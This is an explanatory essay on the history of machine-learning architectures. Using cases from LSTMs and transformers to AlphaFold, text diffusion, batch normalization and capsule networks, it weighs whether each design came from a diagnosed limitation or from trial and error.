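The transformer may look less mysterious if someone can derive it one step at a time. The writer Gwern Branwen outlined such a derivation in 2025 in *You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, a proposal for a tutorial in which each model fixes an obvious weakness of the previous one. In shortened form, the steps are:

1. Predict the next word by counting short sequences of words. This fails for sequences that never occurred in the training text.
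2. Represent each word by a list of numbers, so that what the model learns about "king" also helps with "queen".
3. Slide a small network along the text, as convolution does. Distant words still have trouble affecting each other.
4. Mix all positions together using fixed weights, and add residual connections when the deeper versions train badly.
5. Let the weights depend on the words themselves, at first only within a small neighbourhood.
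6. Extend this to the whole text, which gives attention, and then add position markers and several heads.

Gwern acknowledges that this history is invented. He says the move from the fifth step to the sixth is the trickiest and isn't obvious, and that the choice of normalization depends only on what trains best. He thinks the real transformer and residual networks both came from "a huge amount of trial-and-error".

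Gwern's steps also appear in an order that nobody could have followed at the time. MLP-Mixer, the model he uses for the fourth step, dates from 2021, and researchers introduced his fifth step for language models in 2019. Both came after the transformer and partly in response to it. He also includes only the fixes that lead to the next step. A researcher at the third step in 2015 would have had dozens of plausible ways to help distant words interact, and could not have known which one Gwern would choose ten years later.

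Even so, the reconstruction shows that a path of sensible steps exists, which weakens the idea that the transformer was so strange that only luck could have produced it. But it doesn't favour insight over trial combination, because each model in Gwern's plan predicts text better than the one before. A researcher who understood nothing could follow the same path by keeping whatever lowered the loss, much as Arthur and Polak's program did with its circuits. Insight would be necessary only where a step brings no immediate improvement, and that is most likely at the step Gwern finds hardest to justify.

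His claim about trial and error is well supported for the transformer, since several of its inventors say much the same, but he gives no evidence that it holds for residual networks. Kaiming He and his colleagues, who invented residual networks, had a specific measurement and an argument that led directly to their design, though they may have tried many other things first.

### Comparing the four cases

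The four cases are not fully independent. Hochreiter's analysis led to the LSTM, whose memory cell inspired highway networks, which anticipated residual networks. The transformer contains both attention and residual connections, and its inventors used the same analysis to argue for shorter paths. Hochreiter's unusually good analysis therefore influenced three of the four designs. This is strong evidence of how much a single insight can do, but it makes the cases weaker evidence that insights are common.

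They are also all famous successes. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues had nearly the same diagnosis as Hochreiter, but their remedies did not last. A fair estimate of how often diagnosis leads to a better architecture would have to include cases like theirs, most of which are much harder to find.

| Architecture | Was the limitation stated beforehand? | Did the components exist? | What else did the inventors try? | Did the reason hold up? | Verdict |
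|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yes, in 1991 | Mostly | A cell without gates, and possibly more | Yes, but the cell also needed a way to forget | Insight |
| Attention | Probably, by Bahdanau's account | Mostly | Two earlier versions of the idea | Mostly, though short sentences improved too | Insight, but others would probably have found it soon |
| Residual networks | Yes, in earlier papers | Yes | Three published variants; the rest is unknown | The remedy worked, but its inventors could not explain the underlying failure | Insight about where training failed, but not why |
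| Transformer | Yes, and rival groups shared the diagnosis | Nearly all | A very large number of variants | Yes for parallel hardware, less clearly for the details | Insight for removing recurrence, trial combination for much of the rest |

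## What happened when architectures were moved to new domains

The transformer's inventors wanted to remove recurrence because it makes a translation network process a sentence one word at a time, which leaves chips idle. Image-recognition networks didn't have this problem because they used convolution, which processes every part of a picture at once. Three years later, transformers were nevertheless beating convolutional networks at recognizing images.

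If a design works where the original reason for it doesn't apply, that reason can't fully explain its success. But a reason may apply more widely than the designers had in mind. The transformer's team also wanted short paths between distant words, for example, and that reason could extend to distant parts of an image. People who move a design to a new domain also tend to change it, use new training methods and train on more data. Any of these changes, rather than the original design, could explain the improvement.

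### Treating a picture as a sentence

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and comparing every pixel with every other takes about 2.5 billion comparisons. Researchers had tried to reduce this number by letting each pixel attend only to certain others, but such patterns ran poorly on the available chips. The Vision Transformer of 2020 cuts the image into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide, and so needs only 38,416 comparisons. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by a table of learned weights to get a list of numbers like the one that represents a word. It then adds a marker for the patch's position, and the rest of the network is an ordinary transformer.

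Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on the original transformer, co-wrote *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. According to the paper, the transformer's success with language inspired the work, and the researchers changed the design as little as possible so that they could reuse existing software. Another group had already applied full attention to patches, but its patches were only two pixels wide, which limited it to small images.

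Whether the Vision Transformer did better than ResNets depended on the number of training images. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. When trained on 303 million images, the best Vision Transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54 per cent for a very large ResNet trained on the same collection. In tests on random subsets of that collection, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

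They attributed this to the knowledge about pictures built into convolution, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. A transformer has to learn such facts from examples, and the trained networks had done so. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position markers, and the markers fell into rows and columns, although the network had not been given the grid layout. In the early layers, some attention heads used information only from nearby patches, much as convolution does, while others already used information from most of the picture.

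This resembles Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps at first but a general method later overtakes it. The team had expected some convolution at the start of the network to help at any size, and was surprised that its small advantage disappeared in the larger models.

### A convolutional network with borrowed parts

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) suspected in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* that attention was getting too much credit for transformers' success in vision. New transformers differed from old ResNets in many ways at once, including how they were trained. A mid-sized Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet originally scored about 78 per cent, but another team later got 81.8 per cent from the same design and images with a better training recipe. The transformer's early weakness on small datasets was therefore partly due to how it was trained.

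Liu and colleagues started with a 50-layer ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble the Swin Transformer, a 2021 design that applies attention within small windows of the image. They never added attention. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after each main change, averaged over three training runs.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 76.1 |
| Training recipe used for transformers | 78.8 |
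| Layers distributed as in Swin | 79.4 |
| Picture cut into patches at the start | 79.5 |
| Separate filter for each channel, and wider layers | 80.5 |
| Blocks that are widest in the middle | 80.6 |
| Filter moved to the start of each block | 79.9 |
| Filters 7 dots wide instead of 3 | 80.6 |
| Fewer curved functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalization steps, of the transformer's kind | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the picture | 82.0 |

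The finished network, ConvNeXt, beat a Swin Transformer of similar size, which scored 81.3 per cent. The training recipe alone accounted for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained. It used a different variant of gradient descent, distorted the training pictures more, and made 300 passes through the data instead of 90.

Moving the filter made the network less accurate, and a researcher who kept only immediate improvements would have undone the move. Liu and colleagues kept it because large filters need a lot of computation, and in the new position they work on fewer channels. With larger filters, accuracy returned to 80.6 per cent with about a tenth less computation than before the move. Adding separate layers for shrinking the picture made training break down completely until the team added normalization around them. In both of these small examples, the researchers reached a working design by way of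 a clearly worse one, and in the first they had a specific reason to continue.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because the team picked its changes by their ImageNet scores. The total gain is much too large to be luck, and ConvNeXt also matched or beat Swin at locating objects in pictures, a task the team had not used to choose the changes. When both were trained on 14 million images, the large ConvNeXt scored 87.5 per cent and the large Swin 87.3, so more data did not restore the transformer's lead. Liu and colleagues stress that every change already existed in earlier work on convolutional networks, though nobody had combined them all. They also note that Swin's windows had brought back much of what convolution does.

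Attention therefore did not explain the gap between the two families at these sizes. But Liu and colleagues used the transformer as a guide to narrow hundreds of possible changes to a ResNet down to about a dozen, most of which helped.

### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small units called residues. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Predicting it from the sequence of residues is difficult partly because residues far apart along the chain may touch in the folded protein. The transformer's direct links between distant positions suit this problem at least as well as they suit sentences.

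When two residues in a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species can suggest which pairs are close. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) describes how earlier systems summarized this evidence in a table and treated it as an image. A residual network of the kind used for image recognition converted the table into likely distances between residues. These distances were often inconsistent, so separate physics-based software had to reconcile them.

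In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) replaced most of this with one network, AlphaFold 2. In a 2020 competition on proteins whose structures were still unpublished, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. The network combines borrowed parts with new ones.

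| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Attention | Translation |
| Attention along the rows and columns of a table | Image networks |
| Hiding some of the input and predicting it | BERT, a language model |
| Retraining on the network's own confident predictions | Image recognition |
| Triangle updates | Geometry of distances |
| Invariant point attention | Geometry of rotation |

The triangle updates come from a simple fact. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 9 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 2 keeps a list of numbers zᵢⱼ for every pair of residues i and j, and revises it using each third residue k. In simplified form, one of the revisions adds

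Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ

where the network calculates a and b from its current lists for the pairs ik and jk. Nothing in this formula enforces the limits of 1 and 9. It only lets three related pairs influence each other, and training has to find out how. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi admits that many people, including his own group, had been trying to impose the inequality mathematically. He draws the general lesson that designers should use what they know about a subject to decide which information can flow where.

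In invariant point attention, each residue produces several points in space, defined in its own frame of reference, and residues whose points lie close together attend to each other more. Rotating the whole protein leaves the result unchanged, as it should.

The triangle updates are a good example of insight, since Jumper and colleagues knew that a table of pairs must describe a single object in three dimensions, and designed an operation around that constraint. But they had two versions of the operation, one with attention and one without it, which needed less computation and was developed as a replacement. In testing, either version alone gave accurate structures, but the two together were more accurate, so they kept both.

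Their ablations found that many parts contributed to the accuracy. The most surprising result concerned invariant point attention, the most elaborately geometric part of the network. AlQuraishi points out that removing it changed almost nothing, as long as the network could still feed its output back in as input. Other parts may have compensated for its removal, so this doesn't prove that it is useless. Removing one thing at a time can be misleading. For example, leaving out one large collection of protein sequences lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points out of 100, and leaving out another lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1.

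AlQuraishi thought academic researchers would have needed at least another five or six years to reach the same point. His estimate is speculative, as he had earlier said ten years and a friend had said two. He also said that many of the system's ideas had nothing to do with computing power. Researchers at Facebook had independently published one of the ideas, attention over related sequences, at about the same time.

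Later systems dropped much of the geometry. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the method from proteins to DNA, drugs and other molecules. According to Blopig's *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3*, they kept the triangle updates but replaced invariant point attention with a transformer that gradually removes noise. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that the old design relied on frames and angles that only amino acids have.

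*SimpleFold* (2025) also dropped the triangle updates. It uses only general-purpose transformer blocks, and its largest version, with three billion weights, is competitive on standard tests. But SimpleFold trained on millions of structures predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2, whereas AlphaFold 2 had to learn from roughly 100,000 proteins measured in laboratories. AlphaFold 2's geometric parts probably made up for the scarce data, and then helped produce the data that made them less necessary.

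### From spreading ink to pictures and text

The noise-removing method in AlphaFold 3 came from image generation, and before that from physics. A drop of ink in water spreads until no trace of its shape remains. Reversing this all at once is hopeless, but each tiny step backwards is fairly simple. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) used this idea to train networks to remove noise in small steps, a method now called diffusion. Diffusion is part of the training recipe rather than an architecture, and it works with convolution or attention.

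*Text-to-image Diffusion Models in Generative AI* (2023) sets out the steps. Starting from a picture x₀, each step shrinks the picture slightly and adds a little random noise:

xₜ = √(1 − β) × xₜ₋₁ + √β × noise

With β = 0.02, a hundred steps leave 0.36 times the original picture plus 0.93 times pure noise. A computer can calculate that mixture without going through the steps, so producing training examples takes little computation. The network is given the mixture and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

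Diffusion, a method suggested by physics, took five years to produce excellent pictures. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) got their best results by using a connection they noticed between diffusion and another existing method of learning from noisy data to decide how to weight the errors made at different noise levels. On small CIFAR-10 images, they achieved the best score at the time on a standard measure of realism.

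Diffusion was harder to apply to text, because a word can't be made slightly noisy. One solution adds noise to the lists of numbers that represent words. The other, called masked diffusion, hides a random share of the words and trains the network to fill them in. This method still destroys data gradually and learns to undo the damage, but nothing in it resembles spreading ink, so the physics can't be why it works.

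Diffusion is attractive for text because of its speed. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, explains that a transformer can train on all the words of a text at once but normally has to write them one at a time. Writing this way leaves chips idle, an old problem that the transformer had solved for training but not for writing. A diffusion model can fill many gaps at once, but it makes errors because it chooses the words independently. Given "The ___ that my aunt kept in the shoebox ___", it might put "letter" in the first gap and "were" in the second. It therefore needs several passes to correct its errors.

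Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 and announced that it wrote up to four times faster (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). The model works on blocks of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) gives averages of about 20 tokens per pass and about 1,500 tokens per second on one graphics processor. At that rate, a block takes roughly 13 passes instead of 256. Google made the model by converting an existing one that wrote one token at a time, using less than a tenth as much training text as the original had needed.

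Conversion was attractive because training a diffusion language model from scratch seemed to take a great deal of computation. In 2025 Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as ordinary next-word prediction to fit text equally well. Other groups put the figure at 20 or 23 times for other kinds of text diffusion. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026) reviews these measurements and substantially lowers the figure of 16, so part of the gap came from how people had been training these models.

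Diffusion can outperform next-word prediction when text is scarce and the model has to train on it many times. A likely reason is that each pass can hide different words for the model to predict. There are 1,023 ways to hide at least one word of a ten-word sentence, while next-word prediction repeats the same ten predictions on every pass.

Researchers have not settled which kind of text diffusion is best. Masking had largely replaced the use of noisy lists of numbers, but Dieleman describes a revival of the older approach in 2026. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Mardani (2026) trained models of this older kind with three and eight billion weights that were competitive with masked models in mathematics and programming. He, too, started from the weights of a model that predicts the next word. Text diffusion is now a practical way to gain speed, but most language models still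 write one token at a time.

### A tree search that did not transfer

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a failed transfer in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of training a model to reason. The team had tried to borrow the method of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo searches a tree of possible moves, using a value network to estimate who is likely to win from each position.

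DeepSeek treated a partly finished solution like a position in a board game. It prompted its model to divide each answer into marked steps, used a value model to guide its search for good sequences of steps, and trained both models on the answers it found. Then it repeated the cycle, hoping that each model would improve the other.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. The first is that language allows far more continuations than a board game. A Go player has around 250 legal moves, which makes about 16 million sequences of three moves, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch from each point, but the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better only than similar ones. The second reason is that the value model, which guided every step, was very hard to train, so the cycle of improvement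 stalled.

A simpler method succeeded. DeepSeek's model wrote 16 complete answers to each question, and a program checked the results. Each answer then received the score

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the right answers score about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training this way raised the model's accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Learning from wins and losses, which was one part of the Go programs' method, therefore carried over well even though the tree search did not.

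AlphaGo's search worked because the choices were limited and the value network was good, and DeepSeek found that neither condition held. Its failure fits the usual explanation of AlphaGo's success, and someone might have predicted it from that explanation. But DeepSeek gave its reasons afterwards, and they may not be final. The simpler method had also failed when the team tried it on smaller models, and they would have listed it as a failure too if they had stopped there. DeepSeek warns that its experience doesn't show that tree search cannot work, and it found that search can still improve a finished model's answers. Later in 2025, *DeepSearch* brought tree search back into training, but modified it to choose the next point to explore from the whole edge of the tree instead of working down from the root each time.

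### Guess, analogy or diagnosis

People can move a design to a new domain because it is available, because the new problem resembles one it has already solved, or because they have worked out what limits the existing methods there. The second reason, analogy, fits neither the insight claim nor the combination claim very well. It gives people a reason to expect success, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the present method.

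| Move | Why people tried it | Adaptation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer to images | Analogy with language | Very little, but far more data |
| Transformer's choices to a convolutional network | Mostly guesses, from a list of differences | About a dozen changes, all already known |
| Attention to proteins | Analogy, with diagnosis behind the geometric parts | A great deal |
| Diffusion from physics to images | Analogy | Five years and a better training loss |
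| Diffusion to text | Diagnosis of slow writing, with a remedy borrowed from images | A great deal, including a new kind of noise |
| Tree search to reasoning | Analogy with Go | Considerable, and it still failed |

Most of these moves began with an analogy, and diagnosis mattered more afterwards, when people had to make the borrowed design fit. The triangle updates are the best example. The Vision Transformer is the main exception, because it kept the borrowed design almost unchanged and relied on a huge collection of images to compensate, as the third camp would expect.

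The table cannot show how often analogies succeed, since researchers would hardly have written about most of these moves if they had failed.

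## Whether prior explanations predict which designs work

Researchers seldom publish failed transfers, but they sometimes retest published designs, and the retests can undermine both a design and the explanation for it. If understanding guides success, inventors' explanations should mostly hold up in later tests, and designs with a good explanation should work more often than designs without one. The LSTM fits that expectation, since its inventors correctly diagnosed the vanishing error signal, but several other well-known designs do not.

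### Batch normalization

All the layers of a network learn at the same time. Whenever training adjusts the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training.

Their remedy uses the batch, the small group of examples that a network processes together in one training step. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's weighted sum z before it passes through the curved function:

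ẑ = (z − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

output = γẑ + β

The network learns γ and β, so it can restore the original scale if that works best. Suppose a neuron's sums for a batch of four images are 2, 4, 4 and 6. The rescaled values are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If a change in the earlier layers adds 10 to all four sums, the rescaled values stay the same, so the next layer doesn't have to readjust.

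Batch normalization worked very well. Ioffe and Szegedy added it to one of the best image-recognition networks of the time and counted how many training steps the modified network needed to match the original's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2 |
| With batch normalization | 13.3 million | 72.7 |
| Also with steps 5 times larger and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0 |
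| The same, but with steps 30 times larger | 2.7 million | 74.8 |

When they made the original network's steps five times larger, its weights grew beyond what the computer could represent.

Their evidence for the explanation was much thinner. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, they plotted the inputs to one typical neuron and found that batch normalization kept them steadier. The network also learned faster, but the experiment could not show that the steadier inputs were the cause. Rahimi complained in his alchemy talk that the field relied on the method without understanding it.

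Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, separated the two effects by adding random noise immediately after the normalization and changing the noise's average and spread at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers even less stable than in a network without normalization. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

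They also tried a broader definition of the shift. For each layer, they measured how much the gradient changed when they updated all the earlier layers. By this measure, batch normalization often increased the shift, even though the network learned better.

Santurkar and colleagues think the real benefit of batch normalization is a smoother loss, meaning that the gradient changes less between nearby points. For example, if the loss is ½cw², each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηc. When c is 100, any η above 0.02 makes w overshoot zero by more each time. When c is 10, the limit rises to 0.2, so the step size can be ten times larger. The researchers measured a smoother loss in real networks and proved that, under certain conditions, batch normalization produces one. Other ways of rescaling the numbers helped about as much, although some of them made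 the distributions shift more than in an unnormalized network. They concluded that the success of batch normalization "might be somewhat serendipitous".

This is strong evidence against the original explanation, although the experiments used fairly small networks. The new explanation may not be final either. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a later one, in which batch normalization makes a residual network rely mostly on its shallower paths early in training.

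Ioffe and Szegedy correctly predicted some of their method's consequences, including that it would allow larger steps. One of their arguments for this was algebraic. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by 10 multiplies the sums, their mean and their standard deviation by 10, so the output stays the same and the gradient becomes ten times smaller. Weights that grow too large therefore change more slowly. But their central diagnosis was probably wrong, so the design supports neither the insight claim nor the combination claim.

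### Reasons written after the result

Lipton and Steinhardt use internal covariate shift as an example of speculation that researchers present as explanation. They point out that Ioffe and Szegedy never said how to measure the change in the distributions, which makes the claim hard to test. Other researchers repeated it as fact. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) treated the shift as an established problem and proposed a new design to remove it. Seven years after the noise experiment, *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) still described it as a common problem and presented another solution.

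Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that good results encourage such speculation. Researchers with good results may feel free to add an unsupported story about why the method works, and reviewers may feel they have to accept the paper anyway. Steinhardt admits that he once wrote, without running any experiment to check, that data with many dimensions gives attackers more room to fool a system.

Ioffe and Szegedy probably had their reason before they saw the results, since it shaped details of the design. For example, they normalized the sums that go into the curved function, rather than its outputs, because they expected the sums to have a steadier distribution. They also describe an early attempt that failed because they calculated the normalization separately from gradient descent. Training could keep increasing a neuron's constant term while the normalization subtracted it again, so the term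 grew without limit and the loss stayed the same. Although they were wrong about the main problem, they diagnosed this smaller one correctly. They had to solve it to make the method work, and did so by making the normalization part of the gradient calculation.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves, "Would I rely on this explanation for making predictions?" Someone who relied on the internal covariate shift explanation would have predicted that the noisy network would train badly.

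### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

Noam Shazeer, whose precise diagnosis of the hardware problem helped produce the transformer, later improved it without offering any diagnosis. A transformer alternates attention with a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. The original version multiplies the list of numbers x by a table of weights W₁, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second table W₂:

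max(xW₁, 0) W₂

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first part with a gate:

(f(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here V is another table of weights, f is a curved function, and ⊗ multiplies two lists number by number. In SwiGLU, f(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smoothed form of ReLU. The extra table would give the layer 50% more weights, so Shazeer reduced the layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048, which kept the total at about 4.7 million weights per layer.

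All the components already existed. Other researchers had introduced such gates for convolutional language models in 2016, and the version without a curved function goes back to 2007. Shazeer compared five kinds of gate with three ungated layers, training a model with each to fill in missing pieces of text. The table shows each model's validation loss.

| Function f | Without a gate | With a gate |
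|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU, a smoothed ReLU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish, another smoothed ReLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | not tested | 1.663 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

In Shazeer's tests, every gated layer beat every ungated one. Without a gate, changing the curved function made almost no difference. Adding a gate helped even when the layer had no curved function. Chance probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the results of repeated shorter runs of the same design had a standard deviation of at most 0.01. Shazeer offered no explanation and jokingly attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU, one of the gated designs, became a standard part of large language models even without a theory of why it worked.

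Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation. It studied very wide two-layer networks, whose weights barely move during training. For such a network, each entry Kᵢⱼ in a table K measures how much a training step on example j changes the network's answer to example i. If the entries for pairs of different examples are large, correcting one answer disturbs the others, and training is slow.

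Lyu and colleagues found that a gate multiplies each entry by roughly

(xᵢ · xⱼ) / d

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the inputs, each a list of d numbers of typical size 1, and the dot means multiplying them pair by pair and adding up. This factor is close to 1 when an example meets itself and close to 0 for two unrelated examples. The gate therefore reduces the interference between them.

Take two examples with a factor of 0.5 between them:

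| | Effect on itself | Effect on the other | Fast part of the error (λ) | Slow part of the error (λ) | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9 |
| With a gate | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The error has two parts, one that the two examples share and one in which they differ. Each training step multiplies each part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and each part has its own λ. The part with the larger λ shrinks faster, but it also limits how large η can safely be. The condition number is the larger λ divided by the smaller. With η set to suit the faster part, reducing the slower part to 1 per cent of its initial size takes about 40 steps without a gate and 9 with one.

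Lyu and colleagues proved that, for n random examples, the condition number grows like n/d without a gate but only like n/d² with one. Adding gates also lowered the condition number in a Vision Transformer and in GPT-2, an older language model. The gates hardly changed the difference between the loss on training data and the loss on new data, so the benefit seems to come from faster training.

The theory is a better explanation of why gates help than anything Shazeer had in 2020, but it would be stronger evidence for insight if someone had used it to find the design. The proof also covers only simple networks with random inputs, which are very different from a trained language model.

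### Retesting published changes

Batch normalization and gated layers are both famous successes. A fairer sample comes from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, in which Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 published changes to the transformer. They implemented all the changes in the same software, kept the other settings fixed, and gave most of the modified models about as many weights or calculations as the original, which had 223 million weights. They then tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

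Most of the changes didn't help. Those that did tended to fall into three overlapping groups:

- small changes, such as a different curved function or a simpler kind of normalization
- changes that added weights or made the model slower
- changes that their inventors had developed in the same software

Gated layers belonged to both the first group and the last. SwiGLU reduced the loss from 1.838 to 1.789.

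Some of the designs that failed had plausible reasons behind them. Fixup rescales the starting weights to stop gradients from vanishing or exploding, and it raised the loss to 2.067. Transparent attention adds extra connections to help gradients reach the early layers, and it raised the loss to 1.874. The standard transformer's normalization and residual connections may have already largely solved those problems. If so, the inventors were right that the problems existed, but this network no longer needed their solutions.

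To check for mistakes in their new code, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 settings for one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on their first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary transformer. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain so many failures, though other designs may still have needed different settings.

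A newer retest reached a similar conclusion. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes, almost none of them covered by the earlier study, in a model with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified model three times to measure how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance.

| Result | Number of changes | Number after correcting for 19 comparisons |
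|---|---|---|
| Better | 6 | 2 |
| No clear difference | 7 | 12 |
| Worse | 6 | 5 |

Without the correction, 19 useless changes would produce at least one false result 62 per cent of the time. But the correction may have been too strict. Zhao and colleagues tested seven of the more promising changes again in a model with 3 billion weights, and all seven beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points out of 100. The standard deviation between runs of the smaller model had been only 0.2 points. However, they trained the larger unmodified model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better than they were.

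HybridNorm, one of the two changes that passed the strict test, failed in the larger model, where training broke down in all three attempts. It normalizes the numbers after each feed-forward layer instead of before it. Researchers had shown in 2020 that this placement can make training unstable in deep networks, so someone could have predicted the failure from an existing explanation. But the explanation did not give the depth at which the instability would start, and HybridNorm had worked well with 24 layers before it failed with 28.

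Another result makes the benefit of gates less clear. Zhao and colleagues replaced the unmodified model's SwiGLU layer, which has a gate, with an ungated layer that squares the output of ReLU. With the same number of weights, the average score rose slightly, from 48.3 to 48.8. The increase could be chance, but the ungated layer was clearly not much worse. Since max(z, 0)² equals max(z, 0) × z, the ungated layer also multiplies two signals, and may get some of a gate's benefit without the extra table of weights.

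These retests were not always fair to the original ideas. Some researchers had proposed replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid, partly because this might help with long texts. Zhao and colleagues found that the sigmoid lowered the average score by 16 points, but they trained on passages of only 1,024 tokens. They also left out part of the HyperConnections design because their software could not support it.

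Even so, the two studies are good evidence that a plausible reason and a published improvement are not enough to predict success elsewhere. They are weaker evidence against insight, because neither study rated how specific the reasons were or checked which changes came from trial and error. If nearly every change came with a reason, whether it succeeded or failed, then having a reason is very little help in predicting success.

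### Capsule networks

Capsule networks are a harder case for the insight claim because their inventors had diagnosed the problem they wanted to fix much more carefully than most. Geoffrey Hinton had long argued that convolutional networks recognize objects in the wrong way. These networks often use pooling, which keeps, for example, only the strongest response in each small region of the image. Pooling makes a network less sensitive to small movements, but it also discards the exact positions of the parts. A network may then detect two eyes, a nose and a mouth but not whether they are arranged as a face.

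In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) identified new viewpoints as a likely weakness of these networks. The number of possible views multiplies with each way an object can vary, so an object with ten possible sizes, ten angles and ten degrees of stretching has 1,000 possible appearances. A network that has to learn each one separately needs many detectors or many examples. Capsules were supposed to avoid this by learning how the parts of an object fit together, which stays the same from every viewpoint.

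Each capsule i sends a prediction ûᵢⱼ to each capsule j in the next layer. A procedure called routing decides how much weight cᵢⱼ to give it:

vⱼ = squash(Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ)

bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

The squash function keeps the length of v below 1, so the length can represent the probability that the object is present. The exponential formula used in attention turns the scores b into the weights c. When a capsule's prediction agrees with the combined prediction, its score rises, and the next round of routing gives it more weight.

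The first capsule network did very well on handwritten digits. It had fewer weights than a comparable convolutional network and did better on distorted digits. But nobody made capsules competitive on large collections of photographs. According to *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023), the best capsule network reached about 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The 50-layer ResNet from 2015 reaches 76 per cent.

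Poor hardware support is one explanation, but it can't account for what happened in small networks. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 designs and did not find the intended hierarchy of parts and wholes. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, a typical capsule in the middle layers sent its output to fewer than two others, whatever the image showed. By the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 capsules were still active. The error signal faded on its way back through the layers, much as it had in recurrent networks before the LSTM, so many capsules never learned anything useful. The network still recognized over 99 per cent of the digits, evidently without the hierarchy its inventors had intended.

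Other studies tested the routing itself. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, compared five routing methods and found that the methods often did worse than equal or random weights. Mitterreiter and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which removing the routing made a capsule network better at handling distorted images, the task it was designed for.

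*Limitation of Capsule Networks* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2019) proved that routing also limits what the networks can compute. If every prediction û changes sign, the combined output v changes sign too. The product of û and v stays the same, so the weights c do not change. The output therefore keeps the same length, and the network cannot distinguish an input from its negative. Peer and colleagues proposed a fix. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) offers a proof that the routing procedure settles on a stable answer.

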